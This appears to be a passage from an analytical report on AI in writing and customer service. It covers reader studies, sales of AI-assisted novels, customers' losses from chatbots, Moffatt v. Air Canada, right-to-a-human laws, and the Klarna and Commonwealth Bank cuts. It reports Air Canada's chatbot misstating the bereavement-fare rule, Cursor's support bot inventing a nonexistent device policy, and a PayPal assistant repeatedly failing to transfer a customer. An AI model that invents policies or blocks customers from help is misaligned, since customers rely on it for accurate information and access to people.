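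Many journalists were less impressed, and the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties* describes their anger at Lichtenberg on social media. Readers evidently clicked on the stories, but they did so before reading them, so traffic reflects the appeal of the headline and subject more than the quality of the text. It is also unclear whether the magazine's total traffic rose. If AI-assisted stories made up 40% of what Fortune published, a 20% share of traffic would mean that they averaged far fewer readers than conventional stories. They could still be profitable, because each one takes so little time to produce.

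Another difference from CNET that may matter is that Lichtenberg starts from a document containing the facts and edits the result himself, so he can check it against the document. CNET's tool wrote general explanations, which an editor could check only against outside sources or their own knowledge.

### Readers who don't know the author

Most people can't tell AI-written text from human writing, according to the experiments summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026). Across six of them, with 4,600 participants, people recognised AI-written descriptions of a person 50–52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. With poems, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. However, people who use language models for writing every day identify AI-written non-fiction with high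 accuracy.

Readers who can't tell that a text is machine-written may still like it less than a human one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading creative-writing programmes, as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Readers then saw an unlabelled human text and machine text side by side and chose the better one.

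Trained writers strongly preferred the human texts for both writing quality and how well they matched the author's style. General readers with a college education saw no clear difference in how well the texts matched the author's style, and preferred the machine's writing in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model. They also agreed very little with one another about writing quality. They scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a firm asks a few customers whether its new texts are as good as the old ones, the answers will therefore mostly reflect those customers' tastes.

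The researchers then gave GPT-4o further training on each author's complete works. After that, even the trained writers chose the model's text for quality 58% of the time, and general readers did so 70% of the time. The training and the writing of 100,000 words cost $81 for a typical author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for a book of that length. That price excludes the considerable human work needed to turn the raw text into a coherent novel, and the researchers tested no more than 450 words at a time. Still, the study used models that are now about two years old and compared them with well-trained writers rather than the rushed freelancers who write most commercial copy.

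So ordinary customers may already find a model's short texts as good as a human writer's, or better. Readers with trained judgment still find the human writing better, unless the firm pays to train the model further. However, these experiments tested the style of fiction and not factual accuracy, so they offer little assurance that a model would write a reliable guide to mortgages.

### Readers who do

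Labeling a text as AI-generated often lowers readers' opinion of it, but usually only slightly. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). Half of them also saw a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It slightly reduced interest in the policy and had no clear effect on support for it. About half of respondents in the mid-2024 survey had heard little or nothing about generative AI. People who had first read an explanation of the technology reacted less to the label, so the effect may have weakened as AI became more familiar.

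Studies of fiction have produced conflicting results. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a story of about 200 words labelled as human-written, as AI-written, or not at all. The labels had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed the story or whether they would recommend it, but readers guessed that a story labelled human had taken about two and a half hours to write and one labelled AI far less. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), by contrast, people judging literary style picked AI texts more often when the researchers falsely presented them as human than when the labels were correct. Thirteen AI models showed the same bias. The results may differ because judging style invites a comparison between authors in a way that reading a short story doesn't.

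Readers' reactions to AI-generated news pictures also depend on the publisher's stated reason for using them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports a study by Li and Lu in which readers reacted better when the outlet said the picture protected someone's privacy than when it said the picture saved money. With either explanation, they trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph. Firms that replace illustrators to cut costs are therefore doing so for a reason that readers particularly dislike.

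In another study in the same survey of research, readers said they wanted detailed information about how a news outlet used AI and who supervised it. When they got it, they checked sources more often, but they trusted the outlet less and fewer of them subscribed. A publisher that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose subscribers to one that uses the same tools without disclosing it.

Some readers suspect that a book is AI-written even when no label says so. Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and found that 4.4% included an accusation that the book was AI-written. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. Some reviewers of gardening books also suspected AI, in some cases because the author did not seem to exist. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content. Some may have used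 "AI-generated" as an insult for a dull book, and Dibia did not determine who had written the books. The book that reviewers suspected most still had 4.1 stars, so a buyer who looked only at the rating would not have been warned.

### What sold

The best evidence on sales comes from self-published novels on Amazon. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 of these novels through AI-detection software and matched the results to daily sales. The novels were published between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether it contained AI text.

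| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's advance orders and its first 90 days on sale. On average, a book with more than 25% AI text earned about half as much as one with none. An author who can produce three such books in the time it takes to write one without AI therefore earns more, even if readers like each one less. Many authors seem to have reached the same conclusion. Of the 385 who kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. One romance author, who writes as Coral Hart, reportedly published more than 200 novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 of each.

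Some of these books sell well. The most successful one with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. Together, their share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Their disadvantage was smaller in genres where more of the titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try another book, so they lose only time if it disappoints them.

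The growing supply may also hurt authors who don't use AI. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues report that in seven of eight genre groups, books without AI text published in 2025 earned less on average in their first 90 days than those published in 2023. Average revenue rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text had arrived latest and spread least. The number of books selling in a quarter also grew 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew only ninefold. Much of that difference arises because the sample contains no book published before 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter, but by 2026 most were old ones whose sales had faded. This doesn't affect the 90-day comparison, which measures every book at the same age.

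That pattern fits the idea that cheap books take sales from the others, but it doesn't prove it. Revenue per book had risen in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, and tastes may have shifted towards fantasy for other reasons. The detection software may also have missed AI text in some books in the "none" group. In the experiment with literary styles, it detected 97% of ordinary machine text but only 3% of the text from models with additional training.

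Traditional publishers have more to lose than self-published authors when readers reject a book as machine-made, because their name is also on all their other books. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it. A self-published author can start again under another pen name. Coral Hart, for example, reportedly had 21 pen names.

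## What customers lose, and what the law lets them claim

Customers whose bank or airline answers them with a chatbot can lose much more than a reader who regrets buying a machine-written novel, which wastes a few dollars and an evening. The break-even rule includes customers' losses only when those losses also cost the firm money, for example because an annoyed customer leaves.

### Who bears the loss

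In July 2026 hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, and she contacted the company to recover $125. Its automated assistant couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", but the assistant only repeated the offer. It made the offer four times without connecting her, according to the consumer columnist Elliott (2026) in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*.

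Customers like Pollick lose time even if someone eventually helps them. In the earlier example, the chatbot fails on 20 more contacts in every 100 than human agents do. If each failure takes 40 minutes of a customer's time, worth $18 an hour, the extra failures cost customers an average of $2.40 per contact. Companies don't record this loss in their accounts. If each failure costs the firm $22, it gains 60 cents per contact by replacing its agents, a quarter of what its customers lose.

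The economy as a whole may still gain. Of the firm's $22, $16 comes from customers who leave, and competitors gain most of that. Leaving out that $16, the firm saves $3.80 per contact, which is more than the $2.40 of time customers lose. But the firm gets the saving, and customers share in it only if competition forces prices down.

Some customers give up, and the firm may profit when they do. If a failure creates a 10% chance of losing a customer worth $200, it costs the firm $20 on average. If it also stops that customer from getting a $30 refund, the firm is $10 ahead. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, accuses companies of hiding behind technology to "stymie refunds". This can happen without a manager intending it, because a chatbot that makes refunds hard to get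 has a high containment rate and low refund costs, which both look like success.

Other customers rely on a wrong answer and miss a deadline or buy a ticket they can't return. The firm pays for the loss only if the customer notices the mistake, complains and wins.

People who can't use a chatbot may never contact the firm, in which case its figures omit them. The preamble to Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), notes that digital skills are weaker among older people, people on low incomes and residents of small towns, many of which have no bank branch.

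| Loss | What it costs the firm | What the customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reaching a person | a repeat contact | the hours |
| Problem abandoned | perhaps a lost customer, less any refund it keeps | the money or the unsolved fault |
| Wrong answer acted on | compensation, if the customer claims it | everything unclaimed |
| Chatbot unusable | almost nothing | the cost of finding help elsewhere |

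### What customers gain

A chatbot answers immediately, at any hour, and often in languages that nobody on the staff speaks. Deaf customers may find typing easier than a phone call. People in debt may prefer a machine, since participants in the survey experiment by Goetze and colleagues felt less stigma with one.

At $18 an hour, eight minutes are worth $2.40. If the chatbot spares every customer an eight-minute queue, it saves as much time in total as its additional failures waste. But 80 of every 100 customers each save eight minutes, while the other 20 each end up losing 32. Customers who have unusual problems or struggle to explain themselves in writing are more likely to be among the 20.

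Klarna's figures suggest that its AI assistant made customer service faster. The trade outlet CX Dive reports that the payment company's assistant resolved chats in under two minutes on average in its first month, early in 2024. A year later Klarna said response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat issues matters more, because customers who get a fast wrong answer would normally come back. But repeat issues could also fall because customers gave up, and Klarna didn't publish a comparison with similar customers served by people.

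### What customers say and what they do

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) that "everybody hates" chatbots. The surveys the committee cites are less conclusive. In one, a Data for Progress poll, 70% of Americans found automated phone systems more frustrating than human support. Many of these systems still run on menus, so the result may be weak evidence about language models.

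In the other survey, published in 2024, Ori Faran's company asked 594 consumers whether they would rather wait for a person or start immediately with an AI assistant. 81% said they would wait a minute or more for a person, but only 28% of that group, or about 23% of all respondents, would wait more than five minutes.

Companies that sell contact-centre software sponsor many of the other surveys. According to CX Dive, more than two-thirds of customers in a 2024 Verint survey had had a bad experience with a chatbot, and their most common complaint was that it couldn't answer their questions. In a March 2025 Five9 survey, 86% considered empathy and human connection more important to excellent service than a quick response. But the analyst Justin Robbins told CX Today (*US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service*) that in his own research, Americans seeking help mainly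 want speed, clarity and control. Five9's question makes people choose between empathy and speed and leaves out whether the problem gets solved, which is what a customer with a blocked card wants.

People's dislike of machines looks weaker when they make real choices. In queueing experiments by Kagan and colleagues, the risk of being transferred explained most of this dislike. Job applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's study faced no such risk, and most chose the AI interviewer.

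Behaviour can also reveal damage that a survey misses, as the Chinese borrowers' later missed payments did. On Taobao, by contrast, ratings fell sharply but repeat contacts did not clearly rise.

None of these surveys tracked which customers left, and stated intentions are a poor substitute for that data. Moving a bank account takes an afternoon, so many people who threaten to leave will stay. Some customers will also leave without complaining first.

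### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that did not allow applications after the trip.

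Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. A human agent quoted a discounted fare of about 380 Canadian dollars each way, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned the deadline, so the call did not correct the chatbot's mistake.

Moffatt bought the two flights for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the discount on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

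Moffatt then took the case, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada made three arguments:

- It was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.
- Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website.
- The terms of its contract with passengers excluded the claim.

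Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. For such a claim to succeed, the firm must owe the customer a duty of care and carelessly give untrue or misleading information, and the customer must reasonably rely on it and lose money as a result. Rivers found that the case met all these conditions. He understood the first defence to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

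He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The contract defence failed because Air Canada had not supplied the contract terms.

In February 2024 Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference in fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The fare difference should have been $670.88 on Rivers's figures, but he made two errors of $10 each in his sums.

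Business Law Today points out that the decision has limited legal weight because it came from a tribunal, not a court. A firm that produced clear contract terms might also do better than Air Canada did. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Moffatt's chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada never explained how its software worked, but Rivers thought it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

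Liability raises a firm's failure cost only to the extent that customers make claims. Moffatt needed 15 months, a screenshot and persistence to recover about $650 of the fare, plus about $160 in interest and fees. If one misinformed customer in 20 did the same, the airline would pay about $41 for each customer it misled, and the other 19 would bear their own losses. The award did not compensate Moffatt for the hours spent on the dispute.

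An invented answer can harm a firm even if no one sues. In April 2025, a fault in Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, was logging users out when they switched computers. When one user asked about it, the company's AI support agent said that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. The user posted the reply online, other users announced that they were cancelling, and a co-founder apologised publicly. Unlike airline passengers, who rarely share such experiences with each other, programmers discuss their tools in public forums. They can also switch tools in minutes, so the mistake harmed the firm within days.

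### The right to reach a person

Negligence law compensates customers for bad information, but not when a chatbot keeps them from reaching a person. Several governments are now dealing with that problem directly.

| Rule | Firms covered | What customers get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | large firms, and basic services of any size | a person on request, usually within three minutes | in force, with a period for firms to adapt |
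| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | suppliers of AI systems that deal with people | notice that they are dealing with a machine | due to apply from August 2026 under the original timetable |
| California's AB 1609 | firms with revenue above $500 million | notice, and a person within 15 minutes or an appointment | enacted, applies from 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's proposed rule | any firm doing business in the city | notice, and the option of a person | proposed in October 2026 |
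| Keep Call Centers in America Act | firms that serve US customers | notice, and transfer to a person in the United States | introduced in 2025, not passed by June 2026 |

Spain's law is the strictest of those already enacted. It forbids firms from relying solely on answering machines or similar systems. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point in a chatbot conversation, and the firm must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. Customers who are unhappy with the agent can ask for a supervisor, and the firm may not cut them off because the wait is long. Older and disabled callers get priority, and deaf customers can choose written messages or sign-language interpretation by video. In a dispute, the firm must prove that it complied.

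Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and KPMG (2026) puts the deadline for firms to adapt at 28 December 2026. The law's preamble mentions an adaptation period of only six months, which would have ended in June 2026.

The AI Act's notice requirement is much weaker, because firms must tell customers they are talking to an AI but don't have to connect them to a person. Since 2018, another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has let people demand human intervention when a machine makes an important decision about them. Colorado will introduce a similar right to human review in January 2027. As Elliott notes, such laws cover matters like credit, housing and insurance, so they wouldn't have helped Pollick recover her $125.

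California's law requires large firms to give customers in the state a simple way to ask for a person, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The firm must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits below 15 minutes each and an hour in total. A firm may not present a chatbot as a human, and must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The law exempts hospitals and credit-reporting agencies, as well as telecoms and water services that comply with their own rules. It takes effect on 1 January, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

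New York City's proposal also covers the quality of the answers, and would bar firms from repeatedly giving customers irrelevant or incorrect information. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for the third and any later violation. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and Levine told reporters that the start date would depend on how many comments the proposal received.

The previous US administration announced in 2024 that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would begin writing a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button. According to Elliott, the bureau never proposed the rule. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan bill, would require firms to disclose when customers are talking to AI or to an agent abroad, and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. Firms would have to certify their compliance to the Federal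 Trade Commission every year, according to TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025).

The bill is also meant to protect American jobs, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one of its sponsors. Congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* describes penalties that include the loss of federal grants. A customer with a billing problem gains little from having an agent in the United States, and a firm that now pays $2.50 per contact abroad would pay much more there.

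### For and against

Supporters of California's law argue that chatbots get stuck in loops and repeat scripted answers, so customers lose working hours over simple problems. In *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly warn that "chatbot purgatory" does most harm in urgent matters such as disputed payments and healthcare. The cost calculation above supports this, since a firm will waste more of its customers' time if it doesn't have to pay for it.

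Business groups reply that the rules could make service worse. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote for a coalition that the bill would raise costs and stress employees. InternetWorks, an industry group, argued that time limits push agents to finish quickly instead of solving the problem, and that firms might replace useful chatbots with static help pages. The law's listed supporters are nearly all labour unions and its opponents nearly all industry associations, so both sides have money at stake.

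Lawmakers accepted some of the criticism. An early version of the bill gave firms five minutes to connect a customer. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called that limit too rigid. The final law allows 15 minutes or an appointment, and its definition of services excludes those with a free option.

How many extra staff a time limit requires depends heavily on its length. In the earlier staffing example, 14 agents handle the 200 long calls an hour that remain after a chatbot has taken the simple ones. By Erlang's formula, 82% of callers reach an agent within three minutes. The firm needs 16 agents to get that share above 95%, as Spain's target would require if it applied to each call. California's 15-minute limit requires no additional staff, because more than 99% of callers already get through in that time. That limit matters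 only when the agents are close to overloaded. If 20 more customers an hour call back because the chatbot failed them, about a third of callers wait longer than 15 minutes.

The larger cost could come from customers who ask for a person when the chatbot would have helped them. If the rule cuts the time lost to each failure from 40 minutes to 10, and there are 20 additional failures per 100 contacts, it saves customers $1.80 per contact. The firm pays nothing more for those failures, because in the example those customers already come back to an agent. But each customer who skips a chatbot that would have solved the problem costs the firm $5. The rule costs more than the value of the time it saves once about 36 customers in 100 skip the chatbot in this way, which is more than half of the 65 it can help.

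Faran's survey suggests that many people would skip the chatbot if a person answered within a minute, but far fewer would if the wait were more than five minutes. A firm in California can therefore keep most customers using its chatbot by letting the queue for a person grow to ten minutes. The Spanish rule doesn't allow this, so it protects more customers and costs firms more.

Telling customers that they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing, but it can reduce sales, as it did in the loan-renewal experiment by Luo and colleagues. Firms therefore have a strong reason not to disclose unless the law requires it. This also supports a rule that binds every firm, since an honest firm would otherwise lose business to competitors that don't disclose.

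Only a public prosecutor can enforce California's new law, so a customer who spends two hours on hold can report the firm but can't sue under it for the $36 that the time was worth. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A firm meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply.

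## Customer-service cuts that were reversed, and cuts that were kept

In 2025, before most of these rules existed, two large firms put people back into customer service after handing part of the work to software. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 redundancies. Klarna, the Swedish payment company, started recruiting human agents, but it brought in very few and kept the automation. Journalists still cite Klarna as a firm that rehired because AI fell short, as International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* did in November 2026.

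### Klarna

When Klarna introduced its AI assistant in early 2024, its customer-service agents worked for outsourcers, so the company had none of its own to dismiss. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told CBS News that year (*Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*) that Klarna normally needed about 3,000 of these agents and now needed a little over 2,000. Klarna had laid off about 800 of its own employees in 2022, but he said that none of them were agents and that the layoffs happened because investors' mood had changed. In October 2023 the company stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left. According to Fortune (2024), Siemiatkowski won employees over by promising them part of the savings in higher pay.

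Later accounts often treat these events as one. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had laid off service staff who knew the company well. If Siemiatkowski's account is right, those people worked for outsourcers, which could move them to other clients. Klarna would still have lost their knowledge, but it would have had no layoffs to announce and no former agents of its own to rehire.

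According to Klarna's announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said customers that month were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents.

The assistant thus handled two-thirds of the chats but replaced fewer than a quarter of the agents. It presumably got the shortest and easiest chats, and the agents may also have answered calls and emails.

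The figure of 700 is an estimate. It implies that each agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or one every three minutes. Klarna said customers used to need 11 minutes to resolve a request, so an agent would have had to hold nearly four chats at once, unless the assistant's chats were much simpler than average.

Siemiatkowski put the saving for 2024 at $40 million, about $57,000 for each agent no longer needed. This was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its outsourcers and what it now expected to pay them. Such a saving can be real even if spending on outsourcers rises, because a growing company budgets for more customers.

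Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant and found that it recited help documents and quickly passed him to a person, but he praised it for not making things up. Leggett says customers complained that the assistant's answers were generic and that it failed with complicated questions. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising its service, and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

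Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, points out that this seems to contradict Klarna's own figures. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, the company still claimed that customer satisfaction had not dropped since the assistant's launch.

Siemiatkowski may have been talking about people as much as about software. He promised to invest in the quality of human support and announced a new kind of human agent as the remedy. If Klarna had been buying cheap help from outsourcers, customers with hard problems would have got poor service after the assistant passed them to a human agent, and the assistant's satisfaction scores might not have shown that.

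The improvements Klarna reported that spring, 82% in response times and 25% in repeat issues, are probably the first month's results repeated. The announcement from early 2024 gave the same 25% and a fall from 11 minutes to two, which is 82%. Both figures are therefore weak evidence of how the assistant was doing a year later. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski cited a net promoter score of 73, but that was for the whole company and so included shoppers who never needed help.

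Klarna restored very little human work. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said two new freelance agents had started. The company was also testing what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which agents choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 Swedish kronor, about $41. If that is an hourly rate, it is twice the American median for this work, so Klarna was not just looking for cheaper workers.

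Siemiatkowski hoped these agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna still used through outsourcers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. So thousands of people were still answering Klarna's customers more than a year after the claim about 700 agents. The trial mostly changed who would employ them and on what terms. Fisher describes it as a move from outsourcing to insourcing and suspects it was partly meant to save money.

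On-demand agents could cut the time a firm pays people to wait for the next contact, if enough of them log in at busy times. But the assistant leaves them the hard requests, which take training and practice, and someone who works a few hours a week gets little of either. Fisher also notes that gig workers often have no sick pay or guaranteed minimum wage.

Klarna kept the automation. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would continue to leave vacancies unfilled, apart from hiring the freelance agents. In June 2025 Siemiatkowski responded to the headlines about rehiring by promising both more AI and "a human connection" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*).

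### Klarna's figures since then

In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* dates a figure of more than 850 agents to early 2026, but this is probably the same figure. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) puts the company's claim at 800 agents in February 2026.

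The rise from 700 to 853 is 22%. Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 alone, and the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries in May 2025. So the assistant may be doing more work because Klarna has more customers, rather than because it has learned to solve harder problems.

Despite the claimed saving, spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. Spending per active user fell from about 49 cents to 44, as the number of active users reached 114 million. That 10% fall is useful but much smaller than you would expect from the claim about 853 agents. The category also includes costs other than customer service, so the saving on service alone could be larger or smaller.

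Klarna's *Annual report* for 2025, which the board signed in February 2026, describes outsourced customer service as a strategic choice. The company's AI assistant works around the clock in more than 25 markets, and customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if it can't solve their problem. After phone calls and chats with first-line support, Klarna asks customers whether their problem was solved and how satisfied they were. It could use these answers to compare resolution rates for similar requests with and without the assistant. Outsiders would learn far more about quality from that comparison than from the number of agents the assistant replaces.

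Klarna also reports that revenue per employee reached $1.24 million in late 2025 and, according to Klarna (2026), nearly $1.4 million in early 2026. The agents the assistant replaced were never employees, so removing them doesn't directly change this figure, which makes it a poor measure of what the assistant has achieved.

Siemiatkowski now plans to reduce both groups. He said on a podcast in February 2026 that he expected Klarna's own workforce to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced nobody, its workforce would fall below 2,000 within two years, so it could fill roughly half of the vacancies and still meet the plan. He also said on the podcast that he wanted to rely less on outsourcers, according to Customer Experience Dive. The assistant would answer easy questions, and human help would become a "VIP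 experience", provided partly by agents recruited from Klarna's customers.

The analyst firm Sacra predicts that Klarna will reserve its best human agents for paying members and valuable customers. If Sacra is right, other customers would depend more on the assistant and on whichever human agents happened to be logged in. According to its annual report, Klarna still offers a human to anyone whose problem the assistant can't solve.

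Klarna reversed its cuts only in the strict sense. After cutting human work because of AI, it hired two freelancers, a tiny number beside the 700 agents it no longer needed. Siemiatkowski changed his promises to customers much more than the division of work between people and AI.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs in Customer Service Direct, a unit that answers customers' calls, after introducing an AI voice bot. The cuts amounted to just under 2% of the bank's contact-centre staff, who numbered about 2,400 according to Information Age. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Lee, *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*).

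Even if that was true, 2,000 calls are too few to keep 45 people busy. At 7.8 minutes each, the average in MaxContact's British survey, they take 260 hours, which is the full working week of about seven people. With breaks, holidays and waiting between calls included, the saving might be 10 or 12 jobs. To free 45 agents who spend 60% of their paid time on calls, each of the 2,000 calls would have to last half an hour. The bank may have had other savings in mind, but the fall in calls alone could not have justified the cut.

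The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, disputed that calls had fallen. Its members reported that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. According to the union's *WIN*, the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes, so the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

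In August the bank conceded that calls had risen, which could have happened even if the voice bot worked. If customers needed help 3,000 more times a week and the bot handled 2,000 of those calls, agents would still get 1,000 more than before. But some of the rise could have come from customers calling again because the bot hadn't helped them. Without figures on repeat calls, nobody outside the bank can tell how much of the rise came from each cause.

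The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. After a cut of 2%, only about 2% more work than expected is enough to need everyone back.

The bank apologised to the 45 employees and said it would review how it makes such decisions. It let them keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. Because the bank reversed the cuts within weeks, they mostly damaged the employees' peace of mind and trust in the bank. The union said some of them had worked there for decades and had suddenly faced being unable to pay their bills.

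In its statement, the bank restored the jobs but kept its plans for automation. It did not withdraw the voice bot, and it had been testing a generative AI chatbot called Hey CommBank since late 2024.

### Larger cuts, and a test that ended

Salesforce, the business-software company, made a far larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on *The Logan Bartlett Show* podcast in 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI meant it needed fewer people. The company said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other jobs and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. The reduction of about 4,000 therefore includes transfers and unfilled vacancies as well as any dismissals.

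Salesforce's cut, at 44% of support staff, is proportionally nearly twice Klarna's and more than twenty times Commonwealth Bank's. Unlike a bank, Salesforce sells the software that does the work, so it has a reason to publicise the cut. Zendesk has the same incentive, and its chief executive said in 2026 that AI was already doing up to 90% of the company's own customer service. A vendor that brought back thousands of agents would be admitting a weakness in its own product, so it may keep a cut that another firm would undo. Neither company's figure measures how many customers had their problem solved.

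McDonald's did abandon its system. Ivanova recounts that during a three-year trial of AI ordering at the company's drive-throughs, the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. The software itself was clearly at fault. Such mistakes are easy to notice because the customer is still at the restaurant and can see the order.

Other cuts are hard to classify because the firm denies that AI caused them. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, announced in 2025 that it would cut more than 500 jobs but said its growing use of AI was not the reason. By contrast, the Finance Sector Union had accused Commonwealth Bank of using AI as a cover for ordinary cost-cutting. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* listed offshoring alongside automation as a threat to bank jobs. Information Age reports that the bank had been hiring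 more than 100 software engineers in India to replace hundreds of Australian workers it had dismissed months earlier.

### Why the cuts ran into trouble

The causes at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were different, although the press usually treats the two as the same story.

| Possible cause | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|
| A weak model | Partly: generic answers, trouble with complicated questions | Unclear: rising calls don't show whether the voice bot worked |
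| A wrong forecast of demand | No sign of one | Yes: managers had not expected the rise in calls to last |
| The wrong measure of success | Probably: speed and cost hid a loss of quality | Probably: the reported fall in calls did not show how much work was left |
| Outside pressure | Some, from customers and the press | Strong, from the union and the tribunal case |

A better model would have helped Klarna more than the bank. The faults of Klarna's assistant in 2024 were typical of systems that can do little besides look up documents, and current models with the right tools handle many more requests. The bank's forecast ignored a continuing rise in calls, so a better voice bot would have helped only if it could have handled the extra calls.

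Klarna misjudged, or at first accepted, the quality of service customers got. It does not seem to have misjudged how many agents it needed. Klarna tracked repeat contacts and says it surveys customers about whether it solved their problem, so this is not quite a case of confusing containment with resolution. More likely, managers gave those results less weight than cost, as Siemiatkowski conceded.

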